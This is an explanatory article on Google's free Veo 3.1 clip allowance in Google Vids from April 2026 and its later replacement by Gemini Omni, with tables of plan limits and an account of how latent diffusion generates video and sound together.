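# Free Veo 3.1 Video Generation in Google Vids

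## Google Vids, Veo and the terms used for AI video

On 2 April 2026, Google began letting anyone with a personal Google account make ten short AI video clips a month for free in Google Vids, its browser-based video editor. The clips were generated by Google's Veo 3.1 model. Google has since replaced Veo in the free offer with a newer model, Gemini Omni, and reduced the number of free clips per month.

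Veo is a model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, that generates video with sound from a written description. Vids is a video editor in Workspace, the Google office suite that also includes Docs and Sheets. People can cut footage, add titles and record a voiceover in Vids without using Veo, which is also available in half a dozen other Google products. What Veo 3.1 can produce depends on the product. Clips made in Vids were 720p, a fairly modest resolution, while some other Google products had options up to 4K.

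### Words for describing a clip

Users request a clip by writing a prompt, a description of the scene in ordinary language. Google's example on its Vids help page is a cat in designer clothes on a fashion-week catwalk, with electronic music playing. Google also advises users to include more detail than they might think to. A prompt for a car on a road, for example, might describe the width of the shot, the height of the camera, the colours of the sky at dusk and the glow of the tail lights.

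Text-to-video makes a clip from words alone. In image-to-video, the person also supplies a picture, which the model animates. For these prompts, Google suggests describing only the motion, because repeating what the picture shows confuses the model. Ingredients to Video is Google's name for a looser use of pictures. The person uploads up to three reference images, such as a woman, a yellow mug and an office, and asks for a clip in which the woman drinks from the mug in that office. The model takes the appearance of things from the images and composes the shot itself.

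Each request that produces a clip counts as one generation against the monthly allowance, so rewording a prompt and trying again uses a second. This matters much more to someone with ten generations a month than to subscribers on Google's most expensive plan, who got up to a thousand in the same April update.

A video is a series of still pictures called frames, and the frame rate is the number shown each second. Clips in Vids run at 24 frames per second, the usual rate in cinema, so an eight-second clip holds 192 frames. Resolution is the number of pixels, or coloured dots, in each frame. The labels 720p and 1080p give the number of rows of pixels, while 4K gives roughly the number of columns.

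| Label | Width × height in pixels | Pixels per frame | Compared with 720p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720p | 1280 × 720 | 921,600 | 1 |
| 1080p | 1920 × 1080 | 2,073,600 | 2.25 times |
| 4K | 3840 × 2160 | 8,294,400 | 9 times |

A 4K frame is three times as wide and three times as high as a 720p frame, so it has nine times as many pixels. Most people would struggle to tell the two apart on a phone held at arm's length. On a 4K television, though, hair, fabric and small lettering look soft in a 720p clip, because the clip has only one pixel for every nine on the screen.

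Software can also raise a clip's resolution after the model has generated it, by inferring the missing detail. This is called upscaling, and going from 720p to 4K this way means inferring eight of every nine pixels. Inferred detail is a serious problem in security footage, where the software may invent a number plate, but less of a problem in generated footage, which has no real scene to misrepresent. Because upscaling starts from the finished clip, it will normally sharpen mistakes such as a six-fingered hand rather than correct them.

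The 4K video that Google advertises for Veo 3.1 is upscaled. PetaPixel's *Google Veo 3.1 Updates Promise Even More Realistic AI-Generated Video* (2026) reports that the model itself generates video at up to 1080p. Google's *Veo 3.1 Ingredients to Video* refers to upscaling to both 1080p and 4K, which suggests that some of the 1080p output is upscaled as well. TechRepublic's *Google Upgrades Gemini AI Video* reports that the 1080p and 4K options in the newer Omni 1.1 model also rely on upscaling.

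Programmers use these models through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends a prompt to Google's servers and receives a video file without going through an editing app. Google charges them for each second of video.

### The Veo models

Google announced the first Veo in May 2024. Google's *New generative media models and tools, built with and for creators* described it as a model that could generate 1080p clips longer than a minute. Veo 2 followed in December 2024, with resolutions up to 4K and more realistic physics. Neither version generated sound. Veo 3, released in May 2025, added native audio, meaning that it generates speech, effects and background noise together with the picture. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described the release as the moment AI video left the silent-film era.

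Veo 3.1, released on 15 October 2025, was a smaller step. In *Introducing Veo 3.1 and advanced capabilities in Flow*, Gallegos and Iljic (2025) claimed richer audio, closer adherence to prompts and better results when the model starts from an image. The release also added sound to features that had lacked it, including Ingredients to Video. Gallegos and Iljic are product managers describing their own product, and they gave no measurements to support their claims.

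In January 2026 Google updated the model again but kept the version number, 3.1. The update made clips from reference images livelier, even with simple prompts, and added the upscaling and vertical clips for phone screens. A reviewer who tried making clips from reference images in November 2025 was therefore using a slightly different version of that feature from the one free users had in April 2026.

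### Google Vids, 2024 to 2026

*5 Workspace announcements from Google Cloud Next '24* (Pappu, 2024) introduced Vids on 9 April 2024 as a video app for work. It was due in June for members of Workspace Labs, Google's programme for trying out unfinished features. Google opened it to them on 15 July and made it generally available to customers on selected Workspace plans on 7 November (Google, 2024). PPC Land, a news site for marketers, gives the launch date as April 2024, which is when Google announced the app.

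The AI in this first version mostly assembled existing material. The pictures came from a stock library or from the user's own camera, screen and files. In its November post, Google (2024) described how a user could type a prompt, point to a document in Google Drive, and get a storyboard from Gemini, Google's AI assistant: a sequence of scenes with draft scripts, suggested stock footage and a music track. The user could then replace any of it, and either read the script aloud from a teleprompter or have a synthetic voice read it. Colleagues could work on the same video together, as they would on a shared document. Google intended the product for training courses, help-centre videos and meeting recaps.

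On 6 May, Google (2025) added Veo 2 to the editor so that users could generate new footage. Each clip was eight seconds long, in landscape format, at 720p and 24 frames per second. Google added Veo 3, which also generated sound, on 9 June. One sample prompt from Google (2025) describes a worker in a neon safety vest who stands by a truck, looks into the camera and welcomes new field technicians to their training. Veo 3 was also available to subscribers of Google AI Pro and Ultra, the paid plans for individuals, whereas Veo 2 had been listed only for Workspace customers.

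Google gave free users the Vids editor first and AI features later. On 27 August 2025, it opened a basic version of Vids to all consumers, without the AI features, and gave paying users image-to-video with Veo 3, according to Google's *New gen AI features — and a new, no-cost option* (2025). Vids then had over one million monthly users, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Vids Now Lets You Turn Any Image Into a Video*, a small number for a company whose mail service has well over a billion. In mid-November, Google gave anyone with Gmail some Gemini features previously limited to paying accounts, as PetaPixel's *Google Vids Makes Advanced Gemini Features Free for All Gmail Users* (2025) reported.

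Veo 3.1 entered Vids that same week, on 18 November, but only for paying accounts and only as Ingredients to Video. Google's *Use “Ingredients to Video” from Veo 3.1 to create clips from images* (2025) suggests uses that are still mostly commercial, such as showing one product from several angles or keeping a character's face the same from shot to shot. Google added portrait clips on 13 January, according to its *Ingredients to Video in Veo 3.1 now supports portrait-sized clips* (2026). At the end of April, Google's help page still listed landscape as the only shape for clips with ingredients, but the page is probably wrong or out of date.

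Google's posts also disagree about when Veo 3.1 reached everybody. *Create, edit and star in videos with two Google Vids updates* (Luk, 2026), published in July, dates the rollout to all users to February. Google's spring announcement describes free generation for anyone with a Google account as new that week, and Android Authority's *Google is turning video creation into a one-click experience* (2026) covered it as news on 2 April. Google may have switched existing users to the new model in February and added the free monthly allowance in April, but neither post confirms this. April is the better date for the free offer because the evidence for it was published at the time and includes the number of clips.

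Vids went from Veo 2 to Veo 3 to Veo 3.1 in under a year, but the listed resolution and frame rate stayed the same. Google gave them as 720p and 24 frames per second in May 2025, and the help page still listed those figures at the end of April 2026. Users did gain sound, vertical clips and better pictures.

### Where people meet Veo

Most Veo clips probably come from outside Vids. Gallegos and Iljic counted more than 275 million videos from Flow, Google's AI filmmaking tool, in its first five months. For Vids, Luk reports only "millions of videos" over a year, and a video made in Vids doesn't have to contain a generated clip.

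The products let users do different things with the model. The Tech Outlook's *Google releases improvements, native vertical outputs and more for Veo 3.1* lists which parts of the January update each product received. Among the tools in the professional group, only Vids did not get the higher resolutions.

| Product | What it is | 1080p and 4K options in the January 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Google's AI assistant, on phones and the web | None listed |
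| YouTube Shorts and YouTube Create | YouTube's short-video service and its mobile editing app | None listed |
| Flow | AI filmmaking tool | Yes |
| Google Vids | Video editor in Workspace | No; clips at 720p |
| Gemini API | Access for outside programmers | Yes |
| Vertex AI | Google's cloud platform for businesses | Yes |

Flow and Vids also differed in how long a clip could be. By October 2025, Flow users could lengthen a clip to a minute or more with a feature called Extend, which generates each new stretch from the final second of the one before. Vids did not get an Extend button until June 2026, and Android Authority reported that it added eight seconds to the usual eight. Flow users could also insert a new object into a finished scene and have the model match the shadows and lighting, which programmers using the Gemini API could not do at the October launch. A demonstration reel made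 in Flow is therefore a poor guide to what a free Vids user could make in April 2026, even though both used the same model.

Google has since brought Omni to most of these places. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* announced the first model of that family in May 2026, for paying subscribers in the Gemini app and Flow and at no cost in YouTube Shorts and YouTube Create. By August, Google's help page *Generate videos with Gemini Apps* referred to "Gemini Omni videos". In Vids, paying users got Omni on 16 July, while free accounts stayed with Veo until 23 September, when Google opened a lighter version of Omni to them, as McNeal (2026) reported in *Google's Omni video generator is now free to try in Vids*.

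## What free users were given in April 2026 and what they get now

David Nachum, the group product manager for Google Vids, announced the free offer on Google's blog on 2 April 2026, according to PPC Land. Every personal account would get ten Veo 3.1 generations a month, each starting from a written prompt or a photo. Google suggested uses such as an animated flyer for a neighbourhood party, a greeting card or a quick promo for a side business. Anyone who wanted more clips could upgrade to a paid plan.

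### What came with the ten clips

Google made two other new tools free at the same time. One is a Chrome extension that records the user and their screen from any web page. A recording can run to 30 minutes and opens in Vids for editing. The other sends a finished video straight to YouTube. Previously, people had to export the file from Vids and upload it themselves. Uploads are private by default, so nobody else can watch a video until its maker has checked it in YouTube Studio and made it public or unlisted.

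Among people with personal accounts, only subscribers to Google AI Pro and Ultra got custom music and the new avatar controls. Many Workspace plans for businesses and schools also included both. Lyria 3, Google's music model, composes tracks of 30 seconds to three minutes to fit a description. Vids already had avatars, which are synthetic presenters that speak the user's script, but they mostly stood still. From April, a subscriber could put one in a chosen setting, have it pick up an uploaded product or prop, and change its clothes without changing its face or voice.

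Ultra subscribers and businesses on the equivalent Workspace plan also got a limit of 1,000 clips a month. PPC Land pointed out that Google didn't disclose the previous Ultra limit, so it's unclear how big an increase this was.

Under the limits listed in Google's help pages on 5 April, each personal account also got 50 credits a month for other AI features. Generating an AI-written first draft of a whole video or turning a slide deck into a narrated video used five credits. Creating a synthetic voiceover, generating an image or editing an image used one. Veo clips had their own allowance and used no credits. In one month, a free user could make ten clips, two AI-drafted videos and forty voiceovers. Free accounts had no avatars, music generation or background removal.

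Access through a work or school account depended on the organisation's plan, so Google's statement that "anyone with a Google account" could generate clips was too broad. The table listed no AI clips for Education Fundamentals, Education Standard or Frontline, Google's plan for staff who don't work at a desk. A teacher at a school on Education Fundamentals got no clips through the school account but could generate ten a month through a private Gmail account. Where a plan included AI features, the organisation's administrator could switch them off.

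The offer covered many countries. When Google added image-to-video to Vids in 2025, it withheld the feature from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. By April 2026, the help page listed the AI features as available wherever Google offers Workspace accounts, with no such exception. Language was a bigger limit, because many of those features still worked only in English.

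### Eight seconds at 720p

The announcement described the free clips as "high-quality" but didn't give their length or resolution. The best source for those details is Google's help page on generating clips, which on 30 April listed 720p and 24 frames per second for every generated clip, in landscape or portrait.

That page gives an eight-second length only for clips made from an image. Clips made from text alone were almost certainly the same length, because 9to5Google's *Google Vids adds AI avatars that you can customize & direct* described the free allowance as ten eight-second clips and covered both kinds of prompt. Google's getting-started page for Vids also gave eight seconds for generated clips in general.

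But the getting-started page is unreliable on other points. At the end of May it still listed a choice between Veo 2 and Veo 3 and a limit of 20 clips a day. The page on generating clips could also mislead free users, because Google wrote there that most users could make up to 50 clips a month. That was the standard limit for AI Pro and many Workspace plans, while the separate table listed a limit of ten a month for personal accounts.

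The count reset at midnight Pacific time on the first of each month, so someone in California who discovered the offer on the evening of 30 April could make ten clips that night and ten more the next morning.

Free users could also accidentally lose clips by closing the Vids browser tab, because Vids kept a history of prompts and clips only while the tab stayed open. Each lost clip had used a tenth of the user's monthly allowance. Inserting a clip into a project saved it, and by 24 June Google had added a tip to the help page telling people to do this.

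A month's ten free eight-second clips add up to 80 seconds of video, less than a twentieth of the 30-minute maximum for a Vids project. Earlier in 2026, Google had raised that maximum from 10 minutes for both free and paid accounts. Most of a longer video would have to come from the user's own footage, slides or stock material.

### Free 4K was never part of the offer

The April release did not give free users 4K video, though people sometimes describe it that way. Google opened its January announcement of an update to Veo 3.1 with a list of three improvements, the last of which was upscaling to 1080p and 4K. It then wrote that "these updates" were launching in six places, including Google Vids. Anyone who stopped reading there would reasonably conclude that Vids had 4K.

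Further down, Google listed the 1080p and 4K options for Flow, the Gemini API and Vertex AI only, and a footnote repeated the restriction. The help page listed 720p on both 30 April and 24 June, so Google doesn't seem to have quietly raised the resolution after the free launch.

Ultra subscribers got a hundred times as many clips in Vids as free users, but the help page listed the same specifications for everyone, so their clips were also 720p. They had to use Flow to get 4K clips from Veo 3.1.

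### Why April is the right date

Luk dated the release to all users to February. A July report by PPC Land gave the same date and treated the free allowance of 2 April as a second step. PPC Land was reporting on the update announced in Luk's post, so it probably took the date from there rather than confirming it independently.

Google did open part of Vids to everyone in February. On 4 February, Google (2026) extended three features to all users, whatever their plan:

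- a teleprompter that scrolls as the user reads
- transcript trimming, which cuts words or silences out of a video when the user deletes them from its transcript
- captions in a choice of visual styles

None of these generates video. Trimming wasn't new to people with personal accounts, since PetaPixel reported in November 2025 that Gmail users were getting it, along with AI voiceovers and image editing.

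Google's announcements to Workspace customers also support this. As of 21 February, the posts on Veo 3.1 in Vids listed Workspace plans, AI Pro and AI Ultra, but not ordinary personal accounts. The later posts, from February to July, include no announcement of free clips in February either. Google regularly names personal accounts in these posts when a feature reaches them, as it did on 4 February, although it writes the posts mainly for businesses and could have announced a consumer change elsewhere.

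But Google wrote in its April announcement that free generation was available "as of this week", and by 5 April the help page listed ten clips a month. So free access began in the week of 2 April. Luk may have been thinking of the features released on 4 February, or a change for paying users that Google didn't announce separately.

### June to September: longer clips, avatars and a new model

The allowance stayed at ten clips into the summer. On 17 June, Google let all Vids users extend an existing clip with Veo and start several generations at once (Google, 2026). Running several prompts together reduces waiting but uses up the ten generations quickly.

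Google's post doesn't mention whether an extension counted against the monthly limit. It probably did, since Veo has to generate the extra eight seconds as it would a new clip. In that case the monthly total was still 80 seconds, and a free user could make ten eight-second clips or five continuous 16-second shots. If extensions didn't count, extending each clip once would have doubled the total to 160 seconds.

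Free users in the United States also got avatars that day. *Google now lets you try its custom AI avatars* (Bonggolto, 2026) reported that other countries would follow in the coming months and that free accounts still had ten Veo generations a month. Google's post on the June avatar update lists avatars as available to all personal accounts and doesn't mention a country. The US limit is probably right, though, because Bonggolto used a different Google post about the free release. The update raised the number of ready-made avatars from 23 to 53 and the number of languages they could speak to 24.

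Free and paying users began using different models on 16 July, when Google added Gemini Omni to Vids for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers and most Workspace plans. Google's *Generate higher quality AI video clips and edit any video* (2026) promised more realistic pictures, better physics and more legible text.

The bigger change was that people could now edit a video by typing instructions. Google's examples include correcting the colours, redrawing a scene as anime and removing a siren from the background noise. This also worked on phone footage, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Texas and Illinois, where Google at first allowed edits only to AI-generated video.

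Paying users could also make a personal avatar from a selfie and a short voice recording. Google limited this feature to adults, offered it only in English, and excluded the same European countries. Each avatar had to show only the account holder.

Free users stayed on Veo 3.1 for another ten weeks. On 23 September, Google moved them to a version of Omni called Omni 1.1 Flash-Lite. McNeal reported in Android Authority that free clips would now be 1080p. This was the first increase in resolution for free users since the April launch. If TechRepublic is right that Omni 1.1 reaches 1080p by upscaling, software infers some of the extra detail.

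McNeal also noted that Google didn't mention a limit for free users. By late October, at least, free users got neither ten better clips a month nor an unlimited supply, though the announcement could easily have been read either way.

### Six clips, then sixty seconds

On 24 October, Google's help page listed a limit of six generations a month for personal accounts, with each avatar video counting as one. The page doesn't show when the limit fell from ten. Bonggolto still reported ten on 17 June, so the cut came between then and 24 October, most likely with the switch to Omni in September.

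The new clips could be a little longer. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, gives a maximum of ten seconds for Omni 1.1 Flash. If the Flash-Lite version had the same maximum, six clips came to 60 seconds at most, a quarter less than April's 80. Losing four attempts probably mattered more to most people than losing 20 seconds. Someone trying to get one good shot of a birthday cake could reword the prompt nine times in April but only five in October.

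Google changed the model again on 5 November. Nangia (2026) announced in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* that the new version could generate 15 seconds of video in one go. Oberoi reported that users can choose any whole number of seconds from three to 15, and that free Vids users would get the 15-second clips. It was unclear whether free users would also get the other improvements, such as steadier characters and more natural speech.

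In the Gemini app, Google limited Omni 1.2 to Ultra subscribers. People on the cheaper AI Pro plan couldn't use it there, even though free users could make 15-second clips in Vids.

Two days later, GadgetBond's *Google adds Omni 1.2 Flash to Google Vids* (2026) put the free allowance at three videos a month of up to 15 seconds each, or 45 seconds in all. By 22 November, however, Google itself listed the allowance for personal accounts as 60 seconds of AI video a month, no longer as a number of clips. It had also begun counting avatar videos separately, so free users could make six on top of the 60 seconds.

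| Date in 2026 | Model | Free clips a month | Maximum length of a clip | Resolution | Total seconds a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Veo 3.1 | 10 | 8 seconds | 720p | 80 |
| 17 June | Veo 3.1 | 10 | 8 seconds, or 16 with one extension | 720p | 80, if an extension used a generation |
| 23 September | Omni 1.1 Flash-Lite | Not announced | Probably 10 seconds | 1080p | Unknown |
| 24 October | Omni 1.1 Flash-Lite | 6, shared with avatars | Probably 10 seconds | 1080p | Probably 60 |
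| 7 November | Omni 1.2 Flash | 3, according to GadgetBond | 15 seconds | Not stated | 45 |
| 22 November | Omni 1.2 Flash | No fixed number | 15 seconds | Not stated | 60 |

The 60-second allowance replaced the six-clip one and looks equivalent, since six clips at the old ten-second maximum total 60 seconds. GadgetBond's figure of three clips is harder to explain, because three 15-second clips would leave enough time for a fourth. Google may have capped the number of 15-second clips separately or raised the allowance between 7 and 22 November, or GadgetBond may have got the number wrong. Google's page is later and first-hand, so 60 seconds is the better figure for what a free account gets now.

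The allowance is now measured in seconds. If free users can set the length as Oberoi describes, 60 seconds is enough for twenty clips of three seconds, seven of eight seconds or four of 15. A failed attempt at full length now uses a quarter of the month's allowance, whereas every attempt with Veo in April used a tenth. But users could limit the loss by testing a prompt on a three-second clip before making the long version.

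Free users still have fewer features than subscribers. They can use only the ready-made avatars. Google also warns on the same help page that personal accounts "might have some restrictions" on AI video editing, but doesn't list them. Free users get 50 credits a month for voiceovers, images and first drafts, on the same terms as in April.

### What paying users got

In April, AI Pro cost €21.99 a month and AI Ultra €274.99, according to PPC Land. Google also sells a cheaper plan, AI Plus, whose subscribers have had the same video allowance in Vids as free users through every change since April.

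| Plan | 5 April | Mid-June | 24 October | 22 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal account, free | 10 clips | 10 clips | 6 clips, shared with avatars | 60 seconds |
| Google AI Plus | 10 clips | 10 clips | 6 clips, shared with avatars | 60 seconds |
| Google AI Pro | 50 clips | 50 clips | 500 seconds | 500 seconds |
| Google AI Ultra | 1,000 clips | 250 or 1,000 clips | 2,500 or 10,000 seconds | 2,500 or 10,000 seconds |
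| Workspace Business Starter | 50 clips | 20 clips | 200 seconds | 200 seconds |
| Workspace Education Plus | 200 clips | 20 clips | 200 seconds | 200 seconds |

Ultra has two figures because Google split the plan. By mid-June, it listed an Ultra 5x and an Ultra 20x, with video limits five and twenty times those of AI Pro.

Some organisations lost far more than free users did. Google had given Business Starter and Education Plus customers temporary access to AI features in Vids, guaranteed only until the end of May. By the middle of June, their limits had fallen to 20 clips a month, a 90 per cent cut for Education Plus. AI Pro subscribers kept their clip limit, but their monthly music limits fell from 800 short tracks and 100 full songs in April to 50 and 20 by June.

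Google later changed the paid plans' limits from clips to seconds, allowing ten seconds for each clip. AI Pro went from 50 clips to 500 seconds, and Business Starter from 20 clips to 200 seconds. Because Veo clips in Vids had been eight seconds long, AI Pro subscribers went from 400 seconds of video to 500. Free accounts, which had ten clips, got 60 seconds instead of the 100 they would have received at the same rate.

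The gap between free and paid plans has therefore widened. An AI Pro subscriber could make five times as much video as a free user in April and just over eight times as much by late November. For the largest Ultra plan, the difference rose from 100 times to about 167 times.

Google applies one limit to a whole family sharing a subscription, so each member gets less than these figures suggest. In April, five people sharing an AI Pro plan had 50 clips between them, no more than they would have had with five separate free accounts.

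## How Veo turns a prompt into video with sound

Every Veo clip in Vids, free or paid, was made by the same kind of process, and Google has published little about it. Most of the public information is in one paragraph of Google's *Veo*, the technical report on Veo 3. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025), a summary for developers, gives even less detail about the design. Both documents predate Veo 3.1, but the full Veo 3.1 almost certainly has the same basic design, because Google's *Veo 3.1 Lite Model Card* (2026) places the cheapest 3.1 variant in "the Veo 3 series" and refers readers to the Veo 3 card for its architecture, training data and hardware.

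Veo uses latent diffusion. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture is left. "Latent" means that the model works on a compressed version of the clip instead of on the pixels. Papers on open models describe similar systems in far more detail and help fill in the steps that Google leaves out, though Veo may differ on any particular point.

### Compressing the clip

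An eight-second clip at 720p has 192 frames of 921,600 pixels, and each pixel needs three numbers, for red, green and blue. That makes about 531 million numbers. Most of them are nearly redundant, since a white wall looks much the same from one pixel or frame to the next.

Veo therefore relies on an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses the clip into a smaller set of numbers, called latents, and the decoder rebuilds the clip from them. According to *A Survey on Long-Video Storytelling Generation* (2025), developers usually train the pair by minimising the squared difference between the rebuilt video and the original, plus a penalty that keeps the latents close to a standard bell curve.

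Some earlier systems sampled frames at regular intervals and compressed each one separately. *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes low frame rates and jerkier movement to this approach because it ignores motion. Newer autoencoders also compress across neighbouring frames. Veo's does too, judging by Google's phrase "spatio-temporal video latents".

Google has not published Veo's compression factors. Two open models from Chinese companies, *HunyuanVideo* (2024) and *Wan* (2025), shrink height and width by a factor of 8 and time by a factor of 4, and keep 16 numbers at each remaining position.

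| | Steps in time | Height | Width | Numbers at each position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-second 720p clip | 192 | 720 | 1280 | 3 | 530,841,600 |
| The same clip as latents, with the open models' factors | 48 | 90 | 160 | 16 | 11,059,200 |

A block of 8 × 8 pixels lasting four frames holds 768 colour values, and the encoder replaces them with 16. The diffusion model then has 48 times fewer numbers to handle. (Both open models leave the first frame uncompressed in time, so that a still image can pass through the same encoder. In practice they would take 193 frames and produce 49 steps.)

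Veo's total could be very different. *Latent Bridge* (2026) describes a newer autoencoder, V-RAE, which divides height and width by 16 but keeps 1,024 numbers at each position. With V-RAE, the same clip would take about 177 million numbers, 16 times as many as with Wan's factors.

Compression loses some detail before noise is involved. At the compression factors the open models use, a letter eight pixels high shrinks to a single set of 16 numbers covering a sixth of a second. That may be one reason AI video garbles small lettering. In its report, Google called Veo 3 "still poor at generating text".

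Sound has its own autoencoder. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), an open model, generates audio with its video at 44 kHz, or about 44,000 samples a second. Eight seconds of sound in one channel is about 352,000 numbers, less than a thousandth as many as the picture requires.

### Learning to remove noise

Google's report links to *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, a 2020 paper by Ho, Jain and Abbeel, for the diffusion step. The equations below follow that paper in slightly simpler notation. Google hasn't published Veo's equations, and many recent video models use a closely related method.

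In training, the encoder turns a real clip into latents, and the software mixes random noise into them:

zₜ = √aₜ · z₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

- z₀ stands for the clean latents of the real clip.
- ε is the noise: one random number for each latent, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 (Gaussian noise).
- t is the noise level, a step number that runs from almost clean to almost pure noise.
- aₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers fix in advance for each t. It falls as t rises.
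- zₜ is the noisy result.

If aₜ is 0.64, the software multiplies each latent by 0.8 and adds 0.6 times the noise. A latent of 1.5 with a noise value of −0.5 becomes 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 0.5, which is 0.9. At the highest noise levels, aₜ is close to zero and almost nothing of the clip remains.

A second network, the denoiser, receives the noisy latents, the noise level and a caption describing the clip, and it predicts the noise. Veo's denoiser is a transformer, the type of network also used in chatbots, which can relate any part of its input to any other part. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

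L = E[ ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖² ]

Here c is the caption and ε̂ is the network's prediction of the noise. The squared double bars mean squaring the difference between the true and predicted noise for each latent and adding up the results. E is the average over many clips, noise levels and random draws.

In the example, the network receives 0.9 and the correct answer is −0.5. A prediction of −0.4 adds 0.01 to the loss. Solving the first equation for the clean latent gives exactly 1.5 with the correct answer and 1.425 with the prediction of −0.4.

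The caption matters because heavy noise hides what the clip shows. If the latents could belong to a cat or a car, a network that uses the word "cat" will predict the noise better, so training rewards it for connecting words with pictures. Google says it optimised Veo to follow prompts but doesn't explain how. In LTX-2.3, the open model behind *One Take, Many Cameras* (2026), the text enters through cross-attention, which lets each part of the video draw on the words most relevant to it.

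### From noise to a finished clip

When a user asks for a cat on a catwalk, Veo starts with pure Gaussian noise rather than a real clip. The denoiser predicts the noise in the latents, the software removes some of it, and the cycle repeats until the latents are clean. The decoders then turn the latents into frames and a soundtrack.

Removing all the noise in one step would produce a blur, because the prediction with the smallest squared error is an average over everything that fits the prompt. With many small steps, the model can establish the position of a cat on a catwalk early on and refine details such as its fur later.

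Fresh noise produces a different clip, even from the same prompt. A second attempt is therefore worthwhile, but two clips meant for the same video won't match unless something besides the prompt keeps them consistent.

Many diffusion models also use classifier-free guidance to strengthen the effect of the prompt. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the software exaggerates the difference between them. This makes the clips follow the prompt more closely but vary less. Google's report doesn't mention whether Veo uses classifier-free guidance.

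### One process for picture and sound

According to Google, Veo 3 applies diffusion "jointly" to the audio and video latents, and the model card describes the same arrangement. In the equations, z₀ contains both sets of latents, and the denoiser removes noise from both in the same run. At every step, the partly denoised speech can therefore influence the shape of a speaker's mouth, and vice versa.

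Google hasn't explained how Veo's network connects audio and video. *MM-Sonate* (2026) sorts published designs into unified models, where a single network handles audio and video as one long sequence, and coupled models, where separate streams exchange information during generation. LTX-2.3 and Kandinsky 6.0 Video are both coupled, with cross-attention running in both directions. Kandinsky's developers added a new audio stream to a video stream they had already trained. This is a guess, but Google could have built Veo 3 in a similar way on top of the silent Veo 2.

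The older approach is to generate the video first and add sound afterwards. This works tolerably for footsteps, because an audio model can tell from the frames when each foot lands. Speech is harder, because the user has usually asked for a specific sentence and a silent video model animates a mouth that isn't saying anything in particular. Speakers close their lips for *m*, *b* and *p*, so the audio model would have to fit "welcome to the team" to a mouth that closed at the wrong moments.

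According to *MOVA* (2026), such chained systems also cost more, and errors build up from one stage to the next. The paper names Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 as models that generate picture and sound at the same time. MOVA does this too, so its developers had an incentive to stress the weaknesses of chained systems.

In Google's own tests, raters compared Veo 3 with several rivals, including a chained system in which a separate model, MMAudio, added sound to video from the Chinese model Kling 2.0. Google reports that Veo 3 did best on overall preference. But Veo and Kling differ in so many other ways that the result is weak evidence about the effect of generating video and sound together.

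Joint generation doesn't guarantee that picture and sound will match either. *Harmony* (2025) describes a problem it calls "Correspondence Drift". Picture and sound both start as pure noise, so in the early steps neither is stable enough for the other to line up with. To address this, *Harmony* mixes in easier training tasks, such as generating a video to fit finished speech, or sound to fit a finished video.

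*One Take, Many Cameras* extends the use of finished speech to creating new camera angles for dialogue that has already been recorded. It keeps the recorded audio free of noise throughout and generates only the picture. Producing the sound before the picture can therefore also give well-matched lips, and speech problems arise mainly when the picture comes first. Even so, *MM-Sonate* described synchronised speech in January 2026 as a significant and underexplored challenge.

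### Starting from a picture or an earlier clip

A user who animates a photo gives the model part of the video to start from. In *One Take, Many Cameras*, the encoder turns the supplied picture into clean latents for the first frame, and only the later frames start as noise. Veo probably does something similar, since the programming example in *Introducing Veo 3.1 and new creative capabilities in the Gemini API* (Fortin, Cobo and Vernade, 2025) also treats the picture as the first frame. The model has to invent whatever the photo hides, such as the other half of a woman's face when she turns from profile towards the camera.

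If the photo is neither 16:9 nor 9:16, Google says Vids adds black bars to the clip to fit the nearest supported shape, so it's worth cropping the photo first. Programmers can also supply a last frame and have Veo generate the movement in between, though the Vids help page doesn't list that option.

Ingredients to Video gives the model more freedom, because none of the reference images has to appear as a frame. It could work like the method in *One Take, Many Cameras*, which places the clean latents of an existing video next to the noisy latents of the new one, so that the network can draw on the old footage without having to reproduce it. Whether Veo does the same with ingredient images is unknown.

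Details that the reference images don't show can change from clip to clip. With Google's example of the woman, the mug and the office, three clips may show the same woman and mug but a different view through the office window each time. Google recommends reusing the same images across clips for consistency. In January 2026 Google also claimed that characters now kept their appearance better when the setting changed, but published no measurements with the claim.

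Extending a clip carries a different risk because Veo bases the new footage on the final second, which is only 24 of the clip's 192 frames. A man who walks out of shot two seconds before the end isn't in those frames, so if the prompt brings him back, he may be wearing a different jacket. A voice that stops before the final second should also be at risk of changing. Fortin and colleagues recommend the feature especially for shots with background audio, which usually runs to the end of the clip.

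Mistakes also carry over from one clip to the next. If the lettering on a shop sign is distorted in the final second, the next clip starts with distorted lettering. Building a 64-second video from eight-second pieces takes seven extensions, and each can slightly change the face, the light or the room. Google lists consistency in complex scenes and complex motion as a known limitation of Veo 3, even within a single clip.

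### Upscaling

Upscaling comes after the model has generated the clip's content. Kandinsky 6.0 Video, for example, uses a separate super-resolution model to raise its output to 1920 × 1080. Developers typically train such a model by shrinking sharp footage and having the network restore it. The network learns what fine detail usually corresponds to a softer version of the same footage.

The upscaler adds plausible detail, such as a knit texture on a blurry grey jumper. Going from 720p to 1080p means supplying five of every nine pixels in the new frame, and going from 1080p to 4K means supplying three of every four. The new detail also has to stay consistent from frame to frame, or the knit will shimmer as the wearer moves.

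Google describes Veo's upscaling as "state-of-the-art" but gives no method or test results in the announcement. Vids users didn't have it, so they couldn't use it to sharpen their free clips.

### What Google has disclosed about training

Google trained Veo 3 on video, audio and images. It had several Gemini models write captions for the data at different levels of detail. One clip might have both a short caption, such as "a dog on a beach," and a full paragraph describing the breed, the camera angle, the light and the sound of the waves. These captions are useful because people who upload videos seldom describe what is in them. Google advises Vids users to specify the shot and the lighting, probably because Veo learned from captions that included those details.

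Google says it removed unsafe captions and personally identifiable information, and filtered the videos for quality, safety and "compliance", which it doesn't define. It also removed duplicates based on meaning, so copies of a scene count as the same even if the files differ. Otherwise, a film scene that thousands of people had uploaded would have an outsized influence, and Veo would be more likely to reproduce it.

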